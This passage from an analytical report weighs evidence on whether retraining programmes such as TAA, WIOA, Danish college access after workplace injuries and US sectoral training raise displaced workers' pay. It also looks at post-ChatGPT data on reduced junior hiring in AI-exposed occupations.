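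By either measure, TAA had not moved most participants into better-paid work. Their hourly wages were still below the comparison group's after four years. Of those who had trained for an occupation and were working in the fourth year, 37% were working in that occupation. Younger participants had caught up with the comparison group, but older ones had not. To gain overall, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until they retired. Equitable Growth reports that the evaluation put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, counting both lost earnings and public spending.

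These averages may make the training itself look worse than it was. About half of the participants took income support or other help without TAA-funded training, and people who took income support alone did worst. About half of the trainees finished their courses after the Great Recession began, while people in the comparison group mostly looked for work earlier, when jobs were easier to find. Four years is also a short time to judge a course that may have lasted two years.

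A 2018 study by Benjamin Hyman deals with several of these problems. It covers 20 years of census data and relies on the fact that some government investigators approved many more applications than others did, even from the same industry. Workers had no control over which investigator they got, so chance partly decided who could use TAA.

For example, suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of applications, a strict one approves 60% of similar applications, and everyone approved then trains. If the lenient investigator's applicants later earn $1,000 a year more on average, the extra 20 trainees per hundred applicants must account for the whole difference. Training must then have raised their pay by $1,000 / 0.2, or $5,000 a year. Because the two groups of applicants are similar, as in a lottery, differences in determination or ability cannot explain the gap.

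According to Equitable Growth, Hyman found that trainees in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they studied. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. The gains shrank over time only in states where courses were short. Hyman concluded that the programme benefited society overall.

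Hyman's method estimates TAA's effect on its recipients better than matching does, and his longer follow-up matters just as much. D'Amico and Schochet's follow-up ended when most trainees had been back at work for only a couple of years, in a very weak labour market. However, Hyman's result applies most directly to borderline applications, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would not. Workers whose claims were never in doubt may have gained more or less.

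Even the favourable estimate does not show whether trainees ended up earning more than in their old jobs. A gain of $50,000 over ten years averages $5,000 a year. The long-serving Pennsylvania workers were still losing about 25% of their old pay after five years, or $11,250 a year for someone who had earned $45,000. A course as good as the ones Hyman studied would be worthwhile for someone with that loss, but it would recover less than half of it, and most such trainees would still earn less than before.

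Another part of TAA helped older workers without retraining them. It offered certain people aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job up to half the difference between their old and new wages, with a limit of $10,000 over two years. Hyman and two other economists compared people just above and just below the age limit. They found that this wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% over the first two years and raised earnings by $18,000 over four years, and concluded that it brought the government more revenue than it cost. It worked by reducing the loss from moving to a lower-paid job, rather than by helping people move into better-paid work.

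### Two studies of the same records

Two recent papers use the records that states send to the Labor Department about participants in WIOA and, for earlier years, WIA. Hyman and colleagues found large gains from training, while Jacobs and Canedy concluded that the system did little to move people into safer or better work. The table shows their methods.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
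| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 2012 to 2023 | 2017 to 2023 |
| Main sample | 108,215 periods of training | About 23 million periods of participation, 1.08 million with training |
| Main comparison | Trainees and similar people who had only job-search help | Each participant before and after the programme |
| What counts as success | Higher earnings | Higher earnings, less routine work, or both |
| Follow-up | Three quarters | Four quarters |

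Hyman and colleagues matched trainees with job seekers on AI exposure, year and broad occupation group and, as closely as possible, on age, sex, education, location and several other characteristics. They did not match on earnings before the programme, but these were nearly the same in both groups, which makes the comparison more credible.

In the three quarters after leaving the programme, trainees from AI-exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than matched workers, in 2010 dollars, a gain of roughly 14%. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about $1,950 a quarter. In most years trainees also earned slightly more than they had before the programme, and in the most recent years much more. This is the most encouraging result in the literature on US public training, because these trainees had previously earned about $40,000 a year on average and nearly half were in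 the Dislocated Worker stream.

These figures do not include the wages trainees gave up while they studied. Trainees from exposed occupations spent about five quarters in the programme, and their matches about three. If a trainee would otherwise have earned her old wage of about $11,000 a quarter during the two extra quarters, the delay would cost her $22,000. At a gain of $1,470 a quarter, she would need nearly four years to earn that back. The true cost was probably lower, since many trainees would have been unemployed for part of that time and some had jobs while they trained. But Hyman and colleagues followed people for only nine months after they left the programme, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted long enough to cover it.

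Part of the gain may also have come from advisers rather than courses. People in WIOA's training streams can get individual help as well as a voucher, and in the WIA trial such help raised earnings by about $275 a quarter, according to payroll records. If Hyman and colleagues' trainees got enough extra help, compared with their matches, to have the same effect, it would explain nearly a fifth of the $1,470 gain. Trainees from exposed occupations were also more likely to have a job when they entered the programme (30% compared with 20%), so they may have been easier to employ in ways the matching did not account for.

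Trainees who aimed at AI-exposed occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, less than half the roughly $2,270 gained by those who aimed at less exposed occupations. Hyman and colleagues report a penalty of 29% because they use a less direct comparison, with the $1,470 average gain for all trainees from exposed occupations.

This is weak evidence that learning to work with AI is a mistake. Hyman and colleagues' main results use the 2017 exposure score, which mostly tracks routine office work. Among people entering training, the most common jobs in the top fifth of that score were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. The penalty may only mean that training for a routine office job led to lower pay than training to be a nurse or a truck driver. That would still be useful for a displaced clerk considering a course in office administration to know.

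Hyman and colleagues also ranked 23 groups of occupations by how well people from each one retrained into more AI-exposed work. Office and administrative workers came 22nd. The ranking sounds like a verdict on how well clerks retrain, but its formula makes it something else. Simplified, a group's score is

change in AI exposure × gain in earnings,

with both measured relative to the matched job seekers. The earnings term runs from 0 to 1 and so can never be negative. If people move into less exposed work, the score is negative, and a bigger pay rise pushes it further down. Customer service representatives, the largest occupation in the office group, often became truck drivers or movers. Some of them may have done well out of it and still pulled the group's score down. Paralegals, the largest occupation in the top-ranked group, often moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk, which Hyman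 and colleagues themselves think machines could probably do. The ranking is a better guide to where people went than to whether they gained.

The finding that about 26% to 28% of trainees were "AI retrainable" calls for similar caution. These trainees did at least as well as their match on both earnings and the AI exposure of their new job. If training had no effect on either, and the two were unrelated, about half of trainees would pass each test by chance, and about a quarter would pass both.

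Jacobs and Canedy examined the whole system, including the millions of people who only wanted help finding a job. More than 19 million of their 23 million records come from the public job-search service, which explains why only about 5% of participants received formal training. They gave each participant a score with the formula

score = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine cognitive work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work,

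where each change can range from −1 to 1. Any score above zero counts as a positive outcome, so a small raise in the same occupation is enough. By this generous standard, 61% of people who had formal training had a positive outcome, compared with 58% of those who had not. Among all participants with good enough records, 27% went back to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

The three-point gap does not measure the effect of training, because trainees had earned about half as much as other participants before the programme, and pay that starts low has more room to rise. When Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar non-trainees, the trainees scored 0.009 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to no difference. They warn against relying on this result because the two groups were hard to match. More than 60% of the matches reused a non-trainee already matched to someone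 else.

The share of people with a positive outcome fell steadily with age, from 65% among those aged 20 to 24 to 56% at 40 to 44, 50% at 55 to 59 and 47% at 60 to 64. These figures include people who never trained, so they measure how well people recovered in general. The decline could arise because older people are less likely to recover whether or not they train, or because they benefit less from training. Older and younger students in Washington State made similar gains, which suggests the first explanation.

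Only 49% of participants in the Dislocated Worker stream, the most relevant group for displaced workers, had a positive outcome, compared with 66% in the Adult stream. Jacobs and Canedy attribute the difference to starting pay. Almost any full-time job is a raise for someone who was near the poverty line, whereas a machinist who earned good money for 15 years has to find another well-paid job just to match their old pay.

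Many trainees changed occupation. Before the programme, their most common jobs were customer service representative (4.2%), cashier (3.5%) and freight or stock mover (2.6%). Afterwards, 16.1% drove heavy trucks, the largest group. Another 5.2% were registered nurses, 4.8% were licensed practical or vocational nurses (who need less training), and 3.1% were medical assistants. The share of customer service representatives fell to 3.2%.

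These destinations are mostly licensed or certified jobs outside the office, and some pay well. But the new nurses were not necessarily displaced clerks or factory workers. Hyman and colleagues found that nursing assistants often used training to become registered nurses, a promotion within health care. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of WIOA participants end up in low-paid support jobs with few chances to advance, such as nursing assistant.

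### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A cashier who becomes a truck driver will usually earn more, which is all that matters in Hyman and colleagues' main results. In Jacobs and Canedy's index, she loses points if her new job involves more routine manual work. Suppose her pay component rises by 0.04 and her routine manual component by 0.10. Her score is

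0.5 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.10 = −0.005,

so a move that raised her pay counts as a slight failure. The averages suggest that this happened quite often. On Jacobs and Canedy's own formula, trainees as a group moved into slightly more routine manual work, as one would expect when so many learned to drive trucks. Training could therefore have raised pay by as much as Hyman and colleagues estimate and still have had almost no effect on the index.

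Hyman and colleagues' measure is more useful for judging whether displaced workers ended up better paid, while Jacobs and Canedy's is better for judging whether people will have to retrain again. A truck driver who earns more today may lose the job to a self-driving truck, but would count as a success in the earnings records until then.

Missing occupation codes affect both papers, but Jacobs and Canedy's much more. Local boards can decide whether to record occupations, and many don't. Hyman and colleagues had codes for 22% of training periods and found that people with and without them were broadly similar. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, only about 1% of records have usable codes both before and after the programme, which reduces the 23 million records to roughly 230,000. Judging by their state coverage figures, more than a third of those records come from Mississippi. They reweighted the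 sample to resemble all participants in age, education and other characteristics, but not in where people lived.

Jacobs and Canedy also calculated their index using industries instead of occupations, which covers almost half of all records. In that version, 58% of trainees had a positive outcome, compared with 48% of non-trainees, a gap of ten points instead of three. Industry is a crude guide to how routine someone's job is, because a hospital employs both surgeons and filing clerks. Still, the larger gap shows that the comparison of 61% with 58% is weak evidence.

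Both papers leave out most people who failed to find work, and Jacobs and Canedy think this inflates the papers' success rates. Hyman and colleagues' main sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter studied. When they added people without earnings, the estimated gains barely changed, so this restriction probably does not explain why their results look better.

The state of the labour market may matter most. Hyman and colleagues report that the gains from training came largely from the most recent years in their data, when employers were struggling to hire. They suggest that a certificate is more valuable when employers have to consider applicants they would normally reject. In Jacobs and Canedy's figures, the share of people with a positive outcome was highest, at 65%, in the programme year that began in mid-2020. Many of those people were looking for work during the hiring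 boom that followed. Three years later, the share was 48%.

This explanation, if it is right, would help reconcile the older evaluations with Hyman and colleagues' results. The WIA trial took place when unemployment was high, and many TAA trainees finished their courses in the Great Recession. As the arithmetic above shows, the WIA trial could also have missed a gain of $1,470 a quarter. The explanation would mean that training helps least during waves of layoffs, when the most people need it. But Hyman and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 evaluations, which suggests that training and similar programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

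Nearly all of this evidence predates wide use of LLMs. The last people in Hyman and colleagues' data left their programmes about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and most of those classed as AI-exposed had lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. Jacobs and Canedy measured routine work partly because they thought AI had barely affected employment before 2023, so their results describe how people adapted to earlier computers. Neither paper can show whether LLMs have since made it harder for a retrained clerk to find a better-paid job, or whether the same courses would raise pay today.

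## Longer and employer-linked training that did raise pay

The best evidence that manual workers can retrain into better-paid occupations comes from Denmark. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025) studied people who had an accident at work that permanently reduced what they could earn, such as a carpenter who injures his back in a fall. Like automation, such an accident can prevent workers from returning to their old occupation. These accidents happen more or less at random among people who do the same job, and are about as common as job losses in mass layoffs. The injured workers' earnings fell by about 40% on average and hardly recovered.

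### Carpenters and landscape gardeners

Injured workers who went to college may have differed in other ways from those who did not, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. Humlum and his co-authors avoided this problem by using Danish admission rules. A vocational qualification in carpentry gives direct entry to a bachelor's programme in construction architecture. A qualification in landscape gardening, an otherwise similar trade, does not give entry to any degree, so a gardener would first have to complete three years of high school. Danes choose their trade at about 16, on average 27 years before the accident, so few can have chosen it with study after an injury in mind. If injured carpenters later do better than injured gardeners, access to college is the likely reason.

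The two groups of trades could still differ in other ways. In the working-paper version, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) weighted the groups to be alike in age, health, schooling and occupation. They also compared the earnings of people whom access to college should not have affected. Workers who never had an accident earned similar amounts in both groups, as did injured workers over 55, who did not go back to college even when they could. These checks make the comparison about as convincing as one without random assignment can be.

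Ten years after the accident, workers with access to college were about 10 percentage points more likely to have started a degree, about 10 points more likely to have a job, and about 10 points less likely to receive disability benefits. Access could help only those who used it, so most of the extra students must have ended up working instead of on benefits.

*Changing Tracks* (2023), a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, gives the estimates year by year. Of the workers who went to college because they had access, 44% were employed after five years and 79% after ten. Without access, none would have been working from the second year on, and all would have been on disability benefits by the fifth. "Nearly all" is a safer reading, because the method does not allow a share to fall below zero. These figures describe only people who would study if they could. Many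 other injured workers found some kind of work without a degree.

Most injured workers did not study. Among those with direct access, about 13% enrolled in a degree within ten years. *Rebuilding careers* (2025), an American Economic Association article, puts the share at roughly 30% for people in their twenties and thirties, 7% for those in their forties and almost zero for those over 50. Those who enrolled usually chose three- to four-year degrees related to their old trade, and more than 80% finished. Injured workers rarely took the short courses available, including those for highly skilled jobs.

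### What the 25% means

Retrained workers who had a job ten years after the accident earned 25% more than they had before it, and had moved into occupations that paid considerably more. But in an appendix, Humlum and colleagues compare them with similar people who had no accident, whose pay rose by 21% over the same period. The difference of four percentage points is well within the margin of error.

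About a fifth of the retrained workers were not employed after ten years. If they earned nothing, the whole group earned on average

0.79 × 1.25 ≈ 0.99

times its old pay. The appendix also adds up income after tax, including benefits, over the rest of each person's career. In present value, it comes to about $434,000 for the retrained workers and $438,000 for similar people who had no accident. A degree thus made up for nearly all of a very large loss but did not leave workers better off than if they had never been hurt.

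The Danish government gained even more than the workers. It got back about four times what it spent on tuition and income support, because most of the retrained workers had well-paid jobs and paid tax instead of drawing disability benefits of about $2,700 a month until retirement.

This calculation would not justify sending healthy carpenters to college. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Pay Coal Miners to Go to College?* (2025), Humlum advised against it, because a healthy carpenter would give up four years of wages and has a decent job to go back to. The appendix estimates that workers like these would have had a career income of about $419,000 if they had taken the degree without being injured, $19,000 less than if they had stayed in their trade.

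Retraining also improved mental health. In *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato (2025) used the same admission rules to study injured men from the skilled trades and their partners. They estimate that retraining prevented one case of depression, measured by antidepressant use, for every three men who retrained, and about as many among the partners. The men benefited most while they were still studying, before their pay had risen, which suggests that having something to work towards helped. The partners' benefits grew over time, perhaps partly because more couples separated when the injured man could retrain, while partners of men who could not retrain tended to stay and work less.

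### From an injury in Denmark to a layoff elsewhere

Danish students pay almost no tuition, and injured workers can get an income while they study that equals the disability benefit, about three times the ordinary student grant. The state therefore covers most of C in the payback formula. Teaching costs about $16,500 a year per student, or about $66,000 for a four-year degree, while WIOA's training vouchers average around $2,500. Given this difference in spending, disappointing voucher results don't prove that retraining fails, nor do the Danish results prove that cheap courses work.

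The results also come from fairly young people. The typical injured worker was 43, but those who went to college because they had access were 32 on average. Humlum and his co-authors estimate that about a third of injured workers in their forties could profitably take a degree, several times the share who actually do. That estimate is less certain than the main result because it relies on a model of how the gains change as more people enrol.

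Most layoffs do less lasting damage to earnings than these injuries. Danes who lost their jobs in mass layoffs earned 16% less at first but only 4% less after ten years, according to the appendix. For someone facing a 4% loss, four years at college would rarely pay off. Humlum and his colleagues conclude that retraining works mainly for people from manual jobs whose displacement is long-lasting. They applied this test to mass layoffs, counting people who had been unemployed for at least a year, and found that those who would benefit accounted for about 16% of what layoffs cost the government. These people are a minority, but they include many of those who need help most. Few of them enrol, perhaps because they do not get the special income that injured students receive.

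The kind of work a degree leads to mattered a great deal. Danish nursing assistants have direct access to a nursing degree, but this did not improve their chances of working again after an injury, because nurses also need to be physically fit. Injured carpenters gained because they could train as construction architects, who work mostly at a computer. The same reasoning suggests that a degree leading to more screen work would be less useful to a clerk whose job has gone to an LLM.

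The Danish data end in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, so workers retrained for cognitive jobs that no LLM could yet do. Retrained carpenters may have some protection from LLMs because they know how a building site works. Humlum notes that workers moved within their own field and that no injured tradesmen took up programming. But the study cannot show whether employers would pay as much for a newly qualified construction architect today.

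### Sectoral programmes in the United States

American sectoral programmes, which train people for a single industry, are much faster. They also screen applicants and help trainees find jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants in total. Each evaluation used a lottery to choose among applicants who had passed the screening. The gains in the table are averages for everyone offered a place, including people who never took it up.

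| Evaluation | People and industries | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults; IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental clean-up | 14% | 12% (year 6) |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Low-income adults; computer repair, medical office work, construction, manufacturing | 29% | No later follow-up |
| Project Quest | Low-income adults, mostly Hispanic women; health care | Slight loss, most still studying | 15% (year 11) |
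| Year Up | Aged 18 to 24; IT, business and finance | 39% | 34% (year 5) |

These gains are among the largest for any US training programme in a randomised trial. They also lasted, whereas the effects of older programmes tended to fade. Project Quest paid for support during one to three years of community college, but most of the other courses took less than a year.

The WorkAdvance trial provides the most detail on where the gains came from. MDRC, the research organisation that ran it, enrolled 2,564 people between 2011 and 2013 at four providers in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio. Courses lasted from two to 32 weeks. In the second and third years, people who had won a place earned an average of $1,965 a year more than those who had not, whose earnings averaged $14,636.

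Little of this gain came from working more. Earnings rose by 13%, while the number of quarters in which people had any earnings rose by only about 5%. The extra quarters could explain the whole gain only if people earned more than two and a half times the usual amount in them.

Better-paid kinds of work explain more of it. By the two-year survey, 45% of people offered a place had worked in the target industry in their latest job, compared with 21% of the others. Their occupations typically paid $4,789 a year more and their industries $3,372 more. But newcomers rarely earn the typical wage. Among people who had not won a place, each extra dollar of typical pay in an occupation went with only 23 cents of extra earnings. It would have taken 56 cents to account for the whole gain in the second year, so the move into better-paid occupations explains roughly

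0.23 / 0.56 ≈ 41%.

The same calculation gives about 36% for better-paid industries. The two figures overlap, so they cannot be added. Both are probably too low, because survey answers show only roughly what a job pays. The rest of the gain may have come from better employers within an industry, or from skills that were useful outside it.

The choice of industry mattered as much as it did in Denmark. At Per Scholas, which trained people for IT jobs in New York, earnings rose by 31%. At St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, more people found work in the target fields of pest control and environmental clean-up, but earnings did not rise because those fields paid no better than the jobs people would have had anyway.

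Most participants in these programmes had low incomes, and many had no job when they applied, so few had lost a good wage. In WorkAdvance, the offer of a place raised the share earning more than $30,000 a year from 15% to 19%. A displaced bookkeeper who used to earn $45,000 could complete such a course, earn more than she would have without it, and still earn far less than she used to. The trials therefore show that short training can lift people out of low-paid work, but they are weaker evidence that it can help displaced workers earn more than they did before.

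### Who gets in, and who loses out

Sceptics suspect that these programmes do well because they pick the best applicants. WorkAdvance providers did turn people away. Applicants had to pass checks such as a drug test, and to read and do maths at a sixth- to tenth-grade level. Per Scholas also required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Compulsory interviews and information sessions probably put off less determined applicants.

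Selection of this kind cannot explain the gains, because the people who lost the lottery had already passed the same tests and sat through the same sessions. But employers who know that Per Scholas chooses carefully may hire its graduates on its recommendation, which people who lost the lottery would not have. Part of the gain would then come from the recommendation rather than the course.

WorkAdvance provides a rough test of whether the training itself matters. Two providers began by trying to place half of their participants in jobs before any training. They later trained almost everyone first, and the gains appeared to grow. Katz and his co-authors call this evidence suggestive, because the difference could be due to chance and the providers may also have improved with practice. The training probably matters, but the trials cannot show how much it would achieve without the accompanying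 help.

Jacobs's objection that trainees may take jobs from other applicants is harder to answer, because none of the four evaluations measured what other job seekers lost. Katz and his colleagues cite a large French experiment on job-search help, by Crépon and others, which varied how many job seekers in each area received it. Much of the participants' gain came at other job seekers' expense where unemployment was high, but there was little sign of this where it was low. Sectoral programmes should harm other job seekers less than job-search help does, because they add skills and aim at growing industries where employers have trouble filling posts. This argument would be much weaker for a programme that kept training people for office jobs that employers were cutting.

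### Copying the successes

Some programs have raised pay in more than one cohort. Per Scholas raised second-year earnings by 35% among people who joined around 2004 and by 26% among those who joined around 2012. Between those cohorts, it moved from teaching computer repair to teaching a wider range of IT skills. This is some evidence that trainers can keep up with changing demand, although Per Scholas had eight years to adapt and trainers may have far less time to respond to AI.

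Newer programmes have had mixed results. One in Illinois that trained people for well-paid manufacturing jobs raised second-year earnings by 28%. A programme at Pima Community College in Arizona helped many more people gain health care credentials but had not measurably raised earnings after three years. Project Quest's gains took more than three years to become clear, so it may be too early to call Pima a failure. Three other health care programmes did not measurably raise earnings within three years. Their participants received little more training than the comparison group, and the programmes seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did.

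These failures suggest that a programme can copy the outline of the sectoral model and miss what made it work. A programme that expands to admit many more people may also have to relax its entry requirements, and nobody knows how well less prepared applicants would do. Good employers might run out of openings too. In Denmark, Humlum and his co-authors calculated that training far more injured workers would not push down wages much, but mainly because injured workers are a small share of the workforce. That result would not apply if millions of clerks retrained at once.

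### Why employers leave training to others

Employers often don't teach these valuable skills, and one explanation, from Katz and his colleagues, is that trained workers may leave for competitors. Suppose a firm spends $6,000 on a course that makes a technician worth $3,000 a year more to any employer in the industry, and raises her pay by $1,000 a year. The firm gains $2,000 a year, so it needs three years to recover the cost. If a competitor hires her after two, the firm has lost $2,000 and the competitor has a trained technician without paying for the course. Firms that expect this will train too few people, or teach only what is useful in their own workplace.

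For a worker, the difference between those two kinds of skill can be large. Katz and his colleagues cite a randomised trial in Uganda that gave young people either a vocational course with a recognised certificate or training of the same length inside a firm. The gains from the certified course lasted longer. The participants were poor, and Uganda's labour market is very different from Denmark's or America's, but the result suggests that employer training may have less lasting benefits when it doesn't give workers a credential they can show other employers.

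Employers can share the cost and the risk instead. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, creates courses of two to eight weeks when firms ask for particular skills. It was one of three programmes in the Sectoral Employment Impact Study, all of which raised second-year earnings by 27% to 35%. Year Up is closer to an apprenticeship, with six months in a classroom followed by a six-month internship, often at a large company. Its gains were the largest in the four evaluations, but they cannot be credited to the internship alone, because every participant also had the classroom training and because participants were aged 18 to 24, with no long career to replace.

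### RAISE US

RAISE US, an American non-profit that started in June 2026 with more than $500 million, intends to pay for more training that involves employers. Its founders are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana. According to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), an Associated Press report, the money is for new forms of education and training, beginning with pilot programmes to help workers move into new careers. RAISE US also wants to link schools more closely to employers, and is exploring corporate tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people in work.

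RAISE US's first partners include officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. The companies involved include large employers such as UPS and General Motors, as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which sell AI systems. David Autor is on the advisory board. Involving employers fits the evidence from sectoral programmes, provided that those employers hire the trainees. RAISE US had no results at its launch.

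WIOA spends roughly $500 million a year on training vouchers. At Danish prices, that would cover tuition for about 7,600 four-year degrees, with nothing left for students' living costs. Per Scholas spent about $4,500 more on each participant than the comparison group's services cost. At that price, $500 million would train around 110,000 people, or only about one in 67 of the 7.4 million Americans who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025.

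## Whether better-paid office work is still open to newcomers

Retraining can raise a worker's pay only once an employer hires her in the new occupation, and newcomers usually start at junior level. A bookkeeper who qualifies as an accountant at 45 will apply for many of the same jobs as 23-year-old graduates. If LLMs have closed professional office work to newcomers, junior hiring should fall first. Total employment could hold steady for years afterwards, because most of the people it counts were hired before the change.

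Most studies of junior hiring since ChatGPT appeared sort workers by age, not by whether they are new to the occupation, so they don't directly show how older people who have retrained fare. These people could have better or worse prospects than young workers. An employer might prefer a 45-year-old with years of experience handling invoice errors, or a 23-year-old who will accept lower pay.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

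The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for US employers. The paper covers firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026 and together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks that an LLM could do or speed up, and divides them into fifths.

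They found no widespread displacement. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap between them is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19.

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as it did in less exposed jobs. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

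The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Since 2022 the rate at which young workers leave has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees, but in the payroll data a young accountant with a job is no more likely to lose it than before. Displaced workers are worse off when an occupation shrinks through reduced hiring than through departures, because they need to be hired and job security for existing workers does not help them.

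The type of AI use matters too. Anthropic publishes data on what people use its chatbot Claude for, and whether Claude does the task for them or helps them do it. Where having Claude do the task was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. The link weakened with age and almost disappeared for people over 40. More use of Claude as a helper went with slightly higher employment among people aged 41 and over.

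Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that LLMs replace codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but complement the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. In their data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. The pattern is no longer statistically significant once they account for education, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern is real, it would make classroom retraining less useful. A bookkeeper who takes an accounting course learns mostly codified knowledge. She would have to learn the tacit part on the job, and fewer employers may offer her a job. Her years of bookkeeping might give her an advantage over a new graduate, who has no such practice.

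Experience seems to protect people less in occupations where few workers have degrees. Where fewer than 30% do, employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind for workers up to age 30, not just the youngest. This group probably includes many of the gateway jobs through which non-graduates have moved up, such as bookkeeping clerk and customer service agent.

ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm, so the 19% may not hold for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error. Most of the disagreement came from education, health care and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights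 the survey may explain some of it. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. The 19% is probably too high for young workers in general, but the payroll data look reliable for the industries where a retrained clerk would most often look for professional work.

### Government records, résumés and job adverts

In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a similar decline in government records that link employees to employers, comparing industries within each state instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) reports that hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, though from a smaller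 base of jobs. That fits poorly with the payroll data, in which the gap kept growing. Later government figures should help show whether the drop was a one-off.

Gioino also describes a September 2026 paper that Tucker co-wrote on graduates of the 10% of college subjects most exposed to AI. Their situation is closer to that of retrained workers because they studied for exposed work. After ChatGPT appeared, these graduates' chance of having a job one quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired them. The other half came from graduates moving into different industries, mainly lower-paid ones such as restaurants and retail. The gaps shrank in later years but were still substantial.

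A fall of that size could remove most of the benefit of moving up. Suppose the bookkeeper who used to earn $45,000 trains for an occupation where she could expect $55,000. If her expected pay is 13% lower, she will earn about $47,900, and her gain drops from $10,000 to $2,900 before the cost of the course. But many graduates took jobs below their qualifications long before LLMs. According to an analysis by the Strada Institute and the Burning Glass Institute that Gioino cites, 52% were in jobs that need no degree within a year of leaving college, and 45% were in such jobs a decade later. The graduates in the ten-year figure must have left college well before ChatGPT.

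Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) studied junior positions instead of young people, so their results apply more directly to career changers. According to AI World's summary, they used résumés and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for staff to integrate AI into its work. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, such as having expanded faster during the pandemic. Still, this is some evidence that the decline affects junior jobs in general and not just people in their early twenties.

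*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses job adverts, estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its 2005 to 2019 growth trend, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (cited in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring, not layoffs.

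More than half of the 1.5 million are jobs that were never created, so the estimate depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar growth had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain the whole shortfall. The report's figures on job adverts are more relevant to newcomers and show a smaller change. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. For example, if an average of 30 in every 100 adverts had been for entry-level jobs, the number would now be 28 or 29.

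Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that openings rose in October 2026 by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Across the economy, the share of jobs that were open reached its highest level since May 2024, but the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. One month of extra openings is weak evidence of a recovery until employers fill them, especially as LLMs make it easier to advertise jobs that a company has no definite plans to fill.

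Anthropic's labour market study, published in March 2026, found a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed workers and others. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the study also found a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 got jobs in exposed occupations, which Anthropic called only marginally significant. Hiring of young people into office work can fall without raising unemployment, because a graduate who cannot find an accounting job and takes work in a restaurant is not unemployed.

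### Evidence from other countries

Results from outside the United States are more mixed. According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, researchers have found similar effects in Britain on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. The French Treasury sees signs of a slowdown in young people's employment, but it thinks existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect, partly because firms still use it only modestly.

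French employers expect a larger effect soon. Genre and Parpais, economists at the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Such forecasts are often wrong, but support functions include much of the clerical work that people without degrees have used to move up.

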